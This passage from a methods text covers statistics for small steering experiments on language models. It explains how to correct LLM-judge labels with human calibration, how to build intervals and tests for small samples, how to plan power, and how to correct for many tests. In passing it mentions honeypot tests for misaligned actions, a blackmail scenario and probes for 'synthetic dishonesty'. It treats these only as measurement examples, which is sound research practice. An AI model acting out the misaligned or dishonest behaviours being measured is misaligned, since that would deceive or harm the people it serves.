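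Researchers should therefore check the judge separately in each arm, on randomly drawn outputs. Small audits rarely detect differences in accuracy between arms, so the lack of a significant difference is not a good reason to combine them. Crayton estimates that detecting a 10-point difference in false-positive rates of around 20–30% requires about 292 true negatives per arm, and the wide range in Crayton's own audit was not statistically significant.

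If researchers can't measure accuracy in the steered arm but can limit how much it might differ, they can at least bound the effect. Schultzberg shows that if neither sensitivity nor specificity differs by more than $\eta$ between the arms, the true effect lies between

$$\frac{p_1-p_0-\eta}{Se_0+Sp_0-1} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{p_1-p_0+\eta}{Se_0+Sp_0-1}.$$

With the 90% judge and a limit of 5 points, an observed effect of 16 points implies a true effect between 14 and 26 points. With a limit of 10 points, the false effect of 8 points gives a range from −2.5 to 22.5, which includes the true value of zero. These ranges do not account for sampling error.

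### Correcting many judge labels with a few human ones

Researchers estimate a judge's sensitivity and specificity from a calibration sample, a set of outputs that both people and the judge have labelled. Suppose the judge labels 1,000 outputs in each arm. The judge and people then both label another 100 outputs chosen at random, and the people do so without knowing which arm each came from.

Lee and colleagues estimate sensitivity from the outputs that people marked positive and specificity from those that they marked negative, then put both into the correction formula. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) skips this step and subtracts the judge's average error:

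$$\hat\theta_{\text{PPI}}=\hat p-\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}(\hat Y_j-Y_j).$$

Here $\hat p$ is the judge's positive rate on the large sample, $m$ is the number of human-labelled outputs, and $\hat Y_j$ and $Y_j$ are the judge's label and the human label for output $j$. In the steered arm with the false effect, the judge labels 34% of the large sample positive. If it labels 34 of the 100 calibration outputs positive and people label 20 positive, the correction subtracts 14 percentage points, giving an estimate of 20%.

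A tuned version, PPI++, starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to adjust them:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{PPI++}}=\bar Y+\lambda\,(\hat p-\bar{\hat Y}),$$

where $\bar Y$ and $\bar{\hat Y}$ are the human and judge rates in the calibration sample. If the judge finds the behaviour in 42% of the large sample but only 38% of the calibration sample, the calibration sample probably contains too few positive outputs, so the formula raises the human rate by $\lambda$ times 4 points. Setting $\lambda$ to 0 ignores the judge, and setting it to 1 gives ordinary PPI. Researchers choose the value that minimises the variance.

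These corrections need a calibration sample for each arm. If researchers pool the arms and apply one PPI correction to both, they subtract the same number from each estimate, which leaves the false effect of 8 points unchanged. Pooling is worse with the formula that Lee and colleagues use. The pooled specificity in the example is 85%, so the formula divides the difference by $0.9+0.85-1=0.75$ and inflates the 8 points to nearly 11.

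Reusing an old calibration sample is also risky. Suppose researchers calibrate only on unsteered outputs, where the judge's rate is 26% and the true rate is 20%. PPI then subtracts 6 points from the judge's steered rate of 42% and gets 36%, when the true rate is 40%. Lee and colleagues show that their formula still works when the true rate changes, provided that the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. That is the most doubtful assumption in a steering experiment, so it's safer to label new outputs from the steered arm.

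When each prompt runs in both arms, people can label both outputs for a random subset of $m$ prompts. If $D_i$ is the difference between the two human labels for prompt $i$ and $\hat D_i$ the difference between the judge's labels, the corrected effect is

$$\widehat{\text{ATE}}=\operatorname{mean}_{\text{all prompts}}(\hat D_i)+\operatorname{mean}_{\text{labelled prompts}}(D_i-\hat D_i).$$

The second term estimates how much the judge distorts the effect. In Crayton's matched cases, the distortion was 7.0 points for the certainty prompt, with a 95% interval from 1.3 to 12.8.

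### How calibration widens the interval

A small calibration sample gives only rough estimates of the judge's accuracy, and the final interval has to reflect that. For one arm, Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance as

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta)=\frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n}+(1-\theta)^2\dfrac{Sp(1-Sp)}{m_0}+\theta^2\dfrac{Se(1-Se)}{m_1}}{(Se+Sp-1)^2},$$

where $n$ is the number of judge-labelled outputs, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the numbers of calibration outputs without and with the behaviour. Generating more outputs for the judge reduces only the first term. The denominator magnifies all three when the judge is weak.

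In the example with true rates of 20% and 40%, each arm has 1,000 judge labels and 100 human labels. If we treat the arms as independent, these formulas give the following 95% margins for the 20-point effect.

| Method | Judge with 90% sensitivity and specificity | Judge with 70% sensitivity and specificity |
|---|---:|---:|
| Human labels alone | ±12.4 points | ±12.4 points |
| Correction formula | ±11.6 | ±33.5 |
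| PPI | ±9.6 | ±15.3 |
| PPI++ | ±8.4 | ±11.6 |

A researcher who used the correction formula but treated the 90% judge's accuracy as known exactly would report a margin of only ±5.1 points. Even with unlimited judge labels, the correct margin with the same 200 human labels would be ±10.4 points.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared the methods in simulations of a single rate. Each simulation had 2,000 outputs, of which about 20, 100 or 200 had human labels, and a judge with sensitivity and specificity between 60% and 80%. Uncorrected 90% intervals usually contained the true rate far less than 90% of the time. Intervals from all the corrected methods contained it close to 90% of the time, although those from the correction formula tended to exceed 90% when human labels were scarce, because they were so wide. PPI++ gave intervals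 35–55% narrower than PPI. When the judge's sensitivity and specificity were 60%, the correction formula's intervals were about ten times as wide as those of PPI++.

Chen and colleagues also prove that, for yes-or-no labels in large samples, no standard estimator has a lower variance than PPI++. That result assumes that researchers draw the calibration sample at random from the same outputs. A steering experiment can easily meet this condition, so PPI++ is the better default. The formula that Lee and colleagues prefer is mainly useful when researchers have to rely on a calibration sample with a different true rate.

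Calibration samples can also be too small to support a useful conclusion. Crayton used 48 labelled responses per prompt type to correct a comparison between a neutral prompt and one containing an emphatic claim that the invented thing existed. The estimated effect was 11.3 points using the automatic scorer and 3.2 after correction, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7. Using reference labels for all the cases, the effect was 7.0.

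### When a judge saves human labels

If $\rho$ is the correlation between judge and human labels, the variance of PPI++ in one arm is approximately

$$\frac{\theta(1-\theta)}{m}\left(1-\rho^2\,\frac{n}{n+m}\right).$$

The fraction in front is the variance from the human labels alone, so the judge can remove at most a share $\rho^2$ of it. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) uses the same squared correlation to plan sample sizes. In the example, the 90% judge's 1,000 labels reduce the variance as much as about 94 extra human labels would in the unsteered arm and 134 in the steered arm. For the 70% judge, the equivalent numbers are 11 and 16.

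The correction formula reduces the number of human labels needed only if the judge is accurate enough. Lee and colleagues compared the formula with using the same number of human labels to estimate the rate directly. Their result implies that, if sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% for the formula to do better, even with unlimited judge labels. At 90%, the judge helps only when the true rate is between about 17% and 83%, which excludes many of the rare behaviours that interest safety researchers. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two answers, was accurate enough. A judge was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, which they regard as an easier task.

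A judge's overall accuracy is a poor guide to how many human labels it saves. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) had eight models judge one another's answers to MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. Under the correction formula, only 6 of the 56 pairings saved human labels, and none did on a similar test with images. Claude Sonnet 5 was right 84% of the time when it judged GPT-5.5's answers, but using it would have required four times as many human labels as checking the answers directly. GPT-5.5 answers about 81% of the questions correctly, so a judge that approved every answer would be almost as accurate without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

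PPI++ avoids such large losses because it can give a weak judge little weight. But it estimates that weight from the same few human labels, so it can do worse than human labels alone, as Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) show in *No Free Lunch*. For normally distributed data, it helps only if the correlation between the judge's labels and the human labels exceeds $1/\sqrt{m-2}$, where $m$ is the number of human labels. This threshold is 0.24 with 20 human labels and 0.10 with 100. It may differ for yes-or-no labels, but some minimum correlation is still needed.

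Using judges seems to have saved no human labels in Chen and colleagues' test on real votes from Chatbot Arena. They kept the human labels for 10% of the comparisons between pairs of models, or 41 to 49 labels per pair, and used judges for the rest. The 90% intervals from PPI++ were 0.27 to 0.30 wide, compared with 0.35 to 0.44 for PPI and 0.76 to 0.96 for the correction formula. Chen and colleagues present this as a success for PPI++, which is clearly the best of the three. But with win rates close to 50%, the usual formula for a proportion gives an interval only 0.23 to 0.26 wide from the human labels alone.

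In an experiment with 30 prompts per arm, people can label all 60 outputs, so there is no reason to use a judge for the main result. A judge is worth using when an experiment covers many features and strengths and produces thousands of outputs.

### Errors in the human labels

All these corrections assume the human labels are correct. In *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026), three people compared 200 steered outputs with unsteered ones and decided whether the steered output showed more of a reasoning strategy. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.78. The judge matched the human verdicts 82% of the time, and the humans may have been wrong in some of the remaining cases.

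Choi and colleagues apply the misclassification formula to human labellers as well. If human sensitivity and specificity are both 95%, true rates of 20% and 40% appear in the human labels as 23% and 41%. Correcting a judge against those labels therefore gives an effect of 18 points instead of 20. Human errors can also differ between arms. If the true rate is 20% in both arms but human specificity falls to 90% on steered text, the labelled rates are 23% for unsteered text and 27% for steered text. Hiding which arm a text came from doesn't prevent this, because the steered text is harder to label.

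Small errors in the human labels can also make a good judge look poor. If the true rate is 20%, people with 95% sensitivity and specificity mark 230 of 1,000 outputs as positive, including 40 that don't show the behaviour. The judge with 90% sensitivity and specificity marks 175 of those 230 as positive if its errors are unrelated to theirs, so its sensitivity appears to be 76%.

If researchers know the human error rates, they can recover the judge's true accuracy. Let $a$ be the share of outputs that show the behaviour and that the judge marks positive, and $b$ the share that don't show it but that the judge still marks positive. With human sensitivity $Se_H$ and specificity $Sp_H$,

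$$\Pr(\text{judge yes, human yes})=Se_H\,a+(1-Sp_H)\,b,$$

$$\Pr(\text{judge yes, human no})=(1-Se_H)\,a+Sp_H\,b.$$

In the example, the left-hand sides are 0.175 and 0.085, so $a=0.18$ and $b=0.08$. The true rate is $(0.23-0.05)/0.9=0.20$, so the judge's sensitivity is $0.18/0.20=90\%$, as it should be.

The calculation is valid only if, for a given true label, the judge and the people make their mistakes independently. This will often be false. For example, a hesitant answer that eventually helps the user could mislead both, and the error would go unnoticed because they agree.

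Researchers also need to estimate the human error rates. They can do this by having experts carefully label a subset of outputs and comparing the ordinary labels with the experts' labels, but this adds uncertainty that more ordinary labels can't remove. Choi and colleagues note that without such a subset or repeated labels, one imperfect label per output generally can't determine the true rate. For example, if human labels give a rate of 23%, the true rate could be 23% with perfect labelling or 20% with labels that are 95% accurate.

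Researchers in that position can still report how much the effect depends on the labels. Crayton had a second language model label the 1,200 responses that the reference labeller had already labelled. The two sets of labels differed on less than 5% of the responses, but the effect of the insistent prompt was 7.0 points with one set and 10.7 with the other. The effect of the certainty prompt was 2.3 points with both sets, and changing 7 of the 600 labels could have reduced it to zero.

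## What a small labelled sample can show

Even if every label is correct, 30 prompts are only a sample of the prompts that interest the researcher, and another 30 would have given a somewhat different estimate of the effect. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range. If the experiment were repeated many times, 95% of the ranges calculated this way should include the true effect.

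In the earlier example, the behaviour appeared in 6 of 30 unsteered outputs and 12 of 30 steered ones, an effect of 20 percentage points. It appeared only in the steered output for eight prompts and only in the unsteered output for two.

### Two intervals and an exact test

The usual interval relies on a normal approximation. The average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve, so the interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate. If the researcher treats the arms as independent, the standard error is

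$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n}+\frac{p_0(1-p_0)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.24}{30}+\frac{0.16}{30}}=0.115,$$

and the interval runs from about −3 to 43 points.

But the same prompts ran in both arms, so the researcher can analyse the change on each prompt instead. If $b$ prompts gained the behaviour and $c$ lost it, the standard error is

$$SE=\frac1n\sqrt{(b+c)-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}=\frac{1}{30}\sqrt{10-\frac{36}{30}}=0.099,$$

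and the interval runs from about 1 to 39 points. *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) used this formula to measure gains from fine-tuning, and its paired standard errors were between 18% and 91% of the unpaired ones. Here the figure is 86%, because the outcomes in the two arms are only weakly correlated.

The paired interval excludes zero, which would normally make the effect statistically significant at the 5% level. The exact McNemar test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no outcomes, leads to the opposite conclusion. It uses only the ten prompts whose label changed. If steering had no average effect, each of them would be as likely to have gained the behaviour as to have lost it, like a coin toss. The probability of two or fewer losses is then

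$$\frac{1+10+45}{1024}=0.055,$$

and doubling it, to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction, gives a p-value of 0.11.

### Why the results disagree

The paired interval estimates its standard error from the observed difference, whereas McNemar's test assumes there is no difference, which removes the term $(b-c)^2/n$. The estimate is $6/\sqrt{8.8}=2.02$ standard errors from zero in the interval's calculation, but $6/\sqrt{10}=1.90$ in the test's. The threshold is 1.96, so the interval excludes zero, while even the normal-approximation version of the test gives a p-value of 0.058.

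The rest of the gap arises because ten prompts can split in only a few ways. A 9 to 1 split has an exact p-value of 0.021, and an 8 to 2 split has one of 0.109. A researcher with a 5% threshold can therefore reject only at 9 to 1 or 10 to 0, which would happen by chance 2.1% of the time rather than the intended 5%.

The mid-p version of the test reduces this problem by counting half the probability of the observed split in each direction. For a split of 8 against 2, it gives a p-value of 0.065. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated how often each version would wrongly find an effect at the 5% level. In scenarios with 10 to 30 pairs, the averages were 0.9% for the exact test, 2.1% for mid-p and 3.5% for the normal approximation. These averages are low partly because many scenarios had rates near 0 or 100%. Across all 9,595 scenarios,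 mid-p never exceeded 5%, and the normal approximation peaked at 5.4%. Fagerland and colleagues advise against using the exact test at all.

The mid-p value also has a Bayesian interpretation. Suppose every possible share of gains among the changed prompts seemed equally likely before the experiment. After 8 gains in 10 changes, the probability that losses are really more common than gains is 3.3%, exactly half the mid-p value.

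Researchers still use both versions. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing model evaluations, applies the exact test when fewer than 25 pairs disagree. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) recommends mid-p for samples of 15 to 100. A researcher should choose one before seeing the data, since readers may judge a p-value of 0.065 quite differently from one of 0.11.

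### Intervals for small counts

Several intervals work better than the usual one when counts are small. For a single rate, the Wilson interval contains every candidate rate $\theta$ that satisfies

$$|\hat p-\theta|\le1.96\sqrt{\frac{\theta(1-\theta)}{n}}.$$

The Wilson score interval calculates the standard error from each candidate value of the true rate instead of the observed rate, so it still has width when the observed rate is zero. It is 10–37% for the unsteered arm and 25–58% for the steered arm. The exact Clopper–Pearson interval is slightly wider and guarantees at least 95% coverage.

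For the difference between two rates, Newcombe's method combines the Wilson limits from each arm, and a paired version allows for the correlation between them. The Bonett–Price method takes the normal interval for paired data and adds one imaginary gain and one imaginary loss. A Bayesian method starts with a prior distribution for each rate and updates it with the data. For the example, the 95% intervals are:

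| Treatment of the arms | Method | Effect, in points |
|---|---|---:|
| Independent | Normal approximation | −3 to 43 |
| Independent | Newcombe | −3 to 41 |
| Independent | Bayesian, uniform priors | −3 to 40 |
| Paired | Normal approximation | 1 to 39 |
| Paired | Newcombe, with continuity correction | −1 to 39 |
| Paired | Bonett–Price | −1 to 39 |

The lower bounds of the intervals from the paired methods differ by only about two points, but that is enough to change whether the interval includes zero. With any of these methods, the data are consistent with an effect close to zero and with one almost twice the estimate.

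### The debate over normal approximations

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, argued that language-model evaluations are experiments and should report standard errors. Miller recommended normal approximations, paired comparisons wherever two models answer the same questions, and an adjustment for related questions. Miller assumed a large number of questions. In one worked example, detecting a difference of 3 points takes 969 questions, and Miller suggested that new evaluations contain at least 1,000.

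Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, accept normal approximations based on the central limit theorem (CLT) for larger evaluations, but object to them for specialised tests with tens or hundreds of questions. They simulated evaluations with known success rates and counted how often each type of interval contained the true rate. With 100 questions, the normal 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time, and smaller samples were worse. Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to the intended level at every size. For paired comparisons, only the Bayesian methods they tested did well in small samples.

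In Arawjo's later simulations, which covered more methods, the normal interval for a single rate contained the true rate 80% of the time with 30 items, and the Wilson interval 96%. But Arawjo deliberately included success rates as extreme as 2% and 98%. On samples of 30 drawn from real benchmarks, the normal interval contained the true rate 91% of the time. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern below 50 items, with coverage of about 92.5% for moderate rates but sometimes only 60% for high ones. The normal interval is therefore slightly overconfident for a behaviour that appears half the time and can be badly overconfident for a rare one.

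For paired yes-or-no data, Arawjo prefers the Bonett–Price method to the Bayesian method of Bowyer and colleagues. In the worst scenario, Bonett–Price had coverage of about 92%, against 89% for the Bayesian method. Arawjo also warns against bootstrap intervals, which are computed by resampling the observed data many times, because they were usually too narrow with fewer than 100 items. *evalci* reports a bootstrap interval next to its exact test, so a user with 30 prompts could get an overly conservative test result along with an interval that is too narrow.

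The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Miller's advice to compare conditions on the same questions and to adjust for related questions applies at any sample size. For a steering experiment with 30 prompts, a Bonett–Price interval and a mid-p test are more reliable than methods based on the normal approximation, and just as easy to compute.

### How many outputs are enough

Power is the probability that an experiment will detect an effect of a given size. For a 5% significance level and 80% power, two independent arms each need about

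$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_0(1-p_0)]}{(p_1-p_0)^2}$$

outputs. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power.

| True rates | Effect | Outputs per arm |
|---|---:|---:|
| 20% and 40% | 20 points | about 80 |
| 20% and 30% | 10 points | about 290 |
| 20% and 25% | 5 points | about 1,090 |

Halving the effect roughly quadruples the sample, because the effect is squared in the denominator.

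With paired prompts, an experiment needs about $7.85\,(d-\delta^2)/\delta^2$ prompts, where $d$ is the share of prompts that change label and $\delta$ is the effect. For an effect of 20 points, that is 58 prompts if a third of them change label, as in the example, but 32 if every change is a gain. Researchers can estimate $d$ from a small pilot. The required number also depends on the statistical test. For an effect of 25 points, Fagerland and colleagues found that the exact test needed 49 pairs on average and the mid-p test 43, though they warn against planning a study from these averages.

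Thirty prompts are too few to detect the effect in the example reliably. If the true probabilities matched the observed table, the exact test would detect it in only about 36% of experiments of this size, and the mid-p test in about 47%.

Low power also distorts the results that reach significance. With 30 independent outputs per arm and rates in this range, the estimate has to exceed about 22 points to be significant, so a true effect of 10 points reaches significance only when chance makes it look more than twice as large. If researchers publish only significant results, readers will see mostly exaggerated effects. The next section covers how searching over many features or coefficients makes this exaggeration worse.

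### When the behaviour never appears

Suppose none of 30 steered outputs shows the behaviour. The normal approximation gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 0% to 0%, which would mean that the behaviour never happens. But if the true rate is $\theta$, the probability of seeing no cases in 30 independent outputs is $(1-\theta)^{30}$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$\theta=1-0.05^{1/30}=9.5\%.$$

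A behaviour that occurs almost one time in ten could be missing from the sample. That rate is a one-sided limit, and the upper end of a two-sided 95% Wilson interval is about 11%.

If none of the outputs shows the behaviour, the highest plausible rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of outputs, which gives 10% for 30 outputs and 3% for 100. Ruling out a rate of 1% takes about 300 outputs with no cases. The unsteered Claude Sonnet 4.5 never took a misaligned action in Anthropic's 100 honeypots. If we treat those as 100 independent runs, a true rate of up to 3% is still plausible for similar scenarios.

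Zero counts are common in current work. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) gave models flawed and valid versions of problems, with 18 to 20 of each type. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 each had no false alarms on 20 valid problems of one type, but the one-sided 95% upper bound on the false-alarm rate is still 14%. Comparisons between small samples are also uncertain. If two independent arms each have zero cases in 30 outputs, the estimated effect is zero, but Newcombe's 95% interval runs from −11 to 11 percentage points.

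### Several outputs from one prompt

A researcher with only six prompts might generate five outputs from each to get 30. But if a prompt nearly always leads to a refusal, the fifth refusal adds little information to the first four. The intra-cluster correlation $\rho$ measures how similar outputs from the same prompt are. It is the share of the total variance that lies between prompts, and would be about 0.5 if half the prompts produced the behaviour 15% of the time and the other half 85%.

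With $m$ outputs per prompt, the variance of the average is larger than for independent outputs by a factor known as the design effect, $1+(m-1)\rho$. Dividing the number of outputs by it gives the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{6\times5}{1+(5-1)\times0.5}=\frac{30}{3}=10.$$

The 30 outputs give about as much information as 10 independent ones. Generating more from the same six prompts hardly helps, since the effective sample size cannot exceed $6/0.5=12$.

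A small correlation between outputs in the same cluster can matter when each cluster has many outputs. *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials* shows that a correlation of 0.01 increases the standard error by 4% with 10 observations per cluster, but by 41% with 100. In language models, the correlations can be much larger. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error for an Anthropic model was about three times the naive one. In a steering experiment, prompts written from the same template or about the same invented scenario can also form clusters.

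When every prompt runs in both arms, the correlation that matters for the average treatment effect is between the differences. If prompts vary widely in their baseline rate but steering adds 10 points to each, the baseline variation cancels and repeated differences are nearly as good as independent ones. If steering works on some prompts and not on others, the differences are correlated too. Writing $d_{ij}$ for the difference in pair $j$ of outputs from prompt $i$, Miller gives the standard error as

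$$SE=\frac1n\sqrt{\sum_i\Big(\sum_j(d_{ij}-\bar d)\Big)^2},$$

where $n$ is the total number of pairs. The inner sum keeps outputs from the same prompt together before squaring.

However, this formula needs many prompts. Bowyer and colleagues found that intervals based on such standard errors were too narrow in small samples, while a Bayesian model of the clusters worked well. A simpler option is to average the outputs for each prompt in each arm and analyse one difference per prompt. With six prompts, the 95% interval should extend 2.57 standard errors on each side instead of 1.96, because six differences give only a rough estimate of their variance.

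### Adding prompts or adding samples

If new prompts cost nothing, a researcher should use as many as possible and generate one output from each in each arm. For a total of $T$ outputs with $M$ per prompt, *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) gives the variance of an average as

$$\frac{M\,V_{\text{between}}+V_{\text{within}}}{T}.$$

Raising $M$ increases the error from differences between prompts without reducing the error from random sampling. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) found the same on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, where differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance. Asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as using the same budget mainly for new questions.

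Repeated samples are still useful when prompts are scarce. In one of Miller's examples, an evaluation with 198 questions can detect a difference of 13.2 points between two models with one answer per question, and 7.5 points with ten. By the same formula, spreading those answers over 1,980 questions would bring the figure down to 4.2 points, but nobody may be able to write that many good questions. If a new prompt costs $a$ and an output costs $b$, the best number of outputs per prompt is about

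$$M=\sqrt{\frac{a}{b}\cdot\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{V_{\text{between}}}}.$$

When the two variances are equal and a prompt takes as much work as 25 outputs, it makes sense to sample five outputs per prompt. An elaborate blackmail scenario may take far more work than that to write and check.

When the researcher cares about a fixed set of prompts and has already included all of them, the only way to reduce the remaining variance is to sample more outputs per prompt. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) considers a researcher who draws $M$ items from a set of $N_0$. The choice of items contributes a variance of $(1-M/N_0)S^2/M$, where $S^2$ measures how much the items differ. This falls to zero when $M=N_0$, leaving only the randomness of the outputs.

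That randomness can be large. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, Claude Opus 5 rejected 9 of 18 flawed problems of one type on the first run and 8 on a retest, but its verdict changed on 7 of the 18 without any intervention.

### Why a non-significant result is not evidence of no effect

The exact test in the 30-prompt example gave a p-value of 0.11. A paper might report this as "steering had no effect", even though the best estimate is that steering doubled the rate. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) calls this reading one of the most widespread misinterpretations in science. A non-significant result can mean there is no meaningful effect, or that the sample was too small or too variable to detect one.

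An equivalence test can separate these possibilities. No test can establish that an effect is exactly zero, so the researcher first chooses the smallest effect that would matter, $\Delta$. The researcher then tests two null hypotheses, that the effect is at or below $-\Delta$ and that it is at or above $+\Delta$, instead of the usual null hypothesis of no effect. Both are rejected at the 5% level exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between $-\Delta$ and $+\Delta$. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains this procedure, called two one-sided tests, for psychologists.

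| | 90% interval inside ±Δ | 90% interval extends beyond ±Δ |
|---|---|---|
| **Significant difference from zero** | There is an effect, but it is too small to matter | There is an effect, and it may be large enough to matter |
| **No significant difference** | Any effect is too small to matter | The data can't settle the question |

In the example, the 90% Bonett–Price interval runs from about 2 to 36 points, so the experiment can't show whether the effect is smaller than the 10-point margin. If three prompts had gained the behaviour and three had lost it, the estimate would be zero, but the interval would still be too wide, running from −15 to 15 points. If steering had no average effect and a fifth of the labels changed by chance, the researcher would need about 170 prompts for an 80% chance of establishing equivalence within 10 points.

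*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) reports both kinds of non-significant result in a sycophancy benchmark. With 196 free-form questions, the effect of position on Qwen3-4B was within the 4.5-point margin the researchers had set in advance, so they called it a confirmed null. In a multiple-choice version with fewer questions, they could only bound the effect within 15.2 points, so they called it unresolved.

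Researchers who haven't chosen a margin can report the smallest one their data support. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) does this but calls the results exclusion bounds, because a margin taken from the data can't show that an effect is too small to matter. It calls its widest bounds "inconclusive rather than null". *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) uses similar bounds to report how large the effect could be, because with more than 11,000 paired trials, almost any effect would be statistically significant.

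### Steering a direction for wrong answers

*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (Zolfaghari, 2026) reports a steering experiment with 60 outputs per condition and draws no causal conclusion from it. Zolfaghari made two versions of each of five models with 1.4 to 9 billion parameters, one fine-tuned on correct answers and the other on plausible wrong ones. The paper calls the result "synthetic dishonesty" because there is no evidence that the version trained on wrong answers encodes the right answer and hides it.

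Probes could tell the two versions' activations apart almost perfectly, but they could also distinguish two versions fine-tuned on random subsets of data unrelated to honesty. When Zolfaghari reworded the questions, the probes' AUC fell from nearly 1 to between 0.52 and 0.59. AUC is the probability of ranking a random dishonest example above an honest one, and 0.5 is chance.

To test whether the direction affects behaviour, Zolfaghari added it to the honest models at −2, −1, 1 and 2 times the average activation length. The outcome was the share of wrong answers, judged by whether the text was more similar to a correct or an incorrect reference answer. For four of the models, the results were:

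| Model | −2 | −1 | Unsteered | +1 | +2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55% | 78% | 53% | 80% | 80% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 58% | 43% | 43% | 60% | 62% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 57% | 50% | 45% | 55% | 60% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 50% | 55% | 50% | 48% | 55% |

Zolfaghari judges the effects against a standard error of 6.5 points for each rate. The standard error of a difference between two rates is larger, about 9 points if we treat the conditions as independent. When rates are near 50%, an experiment of this size has 80% power only for effects of about 26 points or more. In Gemma 2 9B, the wrong-answer rate was 3 points higher at +2 than at −2, with an interval from about −14 to 21. This result can't show whether the direction has an effect. Zolfaghari likewise does not treat the lack of a clean effect as evidence that the direction is causally inert.

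Llama's wrong-answer rate rose from 53% to 80% when Zolfaghari added the direction. The interval for that rise is about 10 to 43 points, so sampling error is an unlikely explanation. But the rate rose almost as much when Zolfaghari subtracted the direction at the same strength. Most of the steered Llama outputs that Zolfaghari read were meaningless repetition, which the similarity score still classified as right or wrong. More questions would have narrowed the interval, but the wrong-answer rate still wouldn't have measured honesty.

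Zolfaghari suggests using smaller steps and checking fluency before scoring. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) used pushes of up to 25% of the average activation length and 617 held-out questions per condition. It found a 9.1-point difference between the strongest pushes in each direction (p < 0.001). A test with 60 questions per condition would usually have missed a difference of that size.

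## Testing many features, strengths and stopping points

Suppose a researcher steers a model with each of 50 features, none of which affects the behaviour, and tests each effect at the 5% level. On average, $50\times0.05=2.5$ of the features will seem to work. If the tests are independent, there is a 92% chance ($1-0.95^{50}$) that at least one will. Trying many layers or coefficients also makes false positives more likely, as does checking the results repeatedly and stopping when they look good.

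### Correcting for the number of tests

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 50 features and a significance level of 0.05, a feature counts as significant only if its p-value is at most 0.05/50 = 0.001. This keeps the chance of any false positive at 5% or less.

A small experiment may have too few prompts for any feature to reach that threshold, because the exact test described in the previous section uses only the prompts whose label changed. If ten prompts changed and all ten gained the behaviour, the two-sided p-value is 2/1024, or about 0.002, and the feature fails. If eleven changed and all eleven gained it, the p-value is about 0.00098 and the feature just passes.

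The number of control directions sets a similar limit. *Refit the Probe* (2026) compares each removal with 500 random ones, so its smallest possible p-value is about 0.002. That is low enough for its eight main tests, but 50 tests would need at least 999 random directions. The paper uses Holm's correction, which compares the smallest p-value with $\alpha/K$ for $K$ tests, the next with $\alpha/(K-1)$, and so on, stopping at the first failure. It gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni's correction and never finds fewer effects.

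### Controlling the false discovery rate

A researcher screening thousands of features may accept a few false positives if most of the selected features are real. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. To keep it below $q$, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values, finds the largest rank $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)}\le\frac{k}{K}\,q,$$

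and accepts the first $k$ results. Suppose the five smallest of 50 p-values are as follows, and $q$ is 5%:

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.0015 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| 3 | 0.0028 | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| 4 | 0.0039 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| 5 | 0.0120 | 0.001 | 0.005 |

Bonferroni accepts one feature and Benjamini–Hochberg accepts four, provided that no later p-value falls below its own threshold.

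Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, used this procedure on features that respond to a single word. They removed the features and measured the change in the model's logit for that word. This lowered the logit significantly more than removing random features of similar strength in 178 of 208 tests, one for each layer of seven combinations of model and SAE. At a false discovery rate of 5%, about nine of the 178 significant results could be false. Even a significant effect can be small. For content nouns, the largest category, the logit fell by only 0.063 on average.

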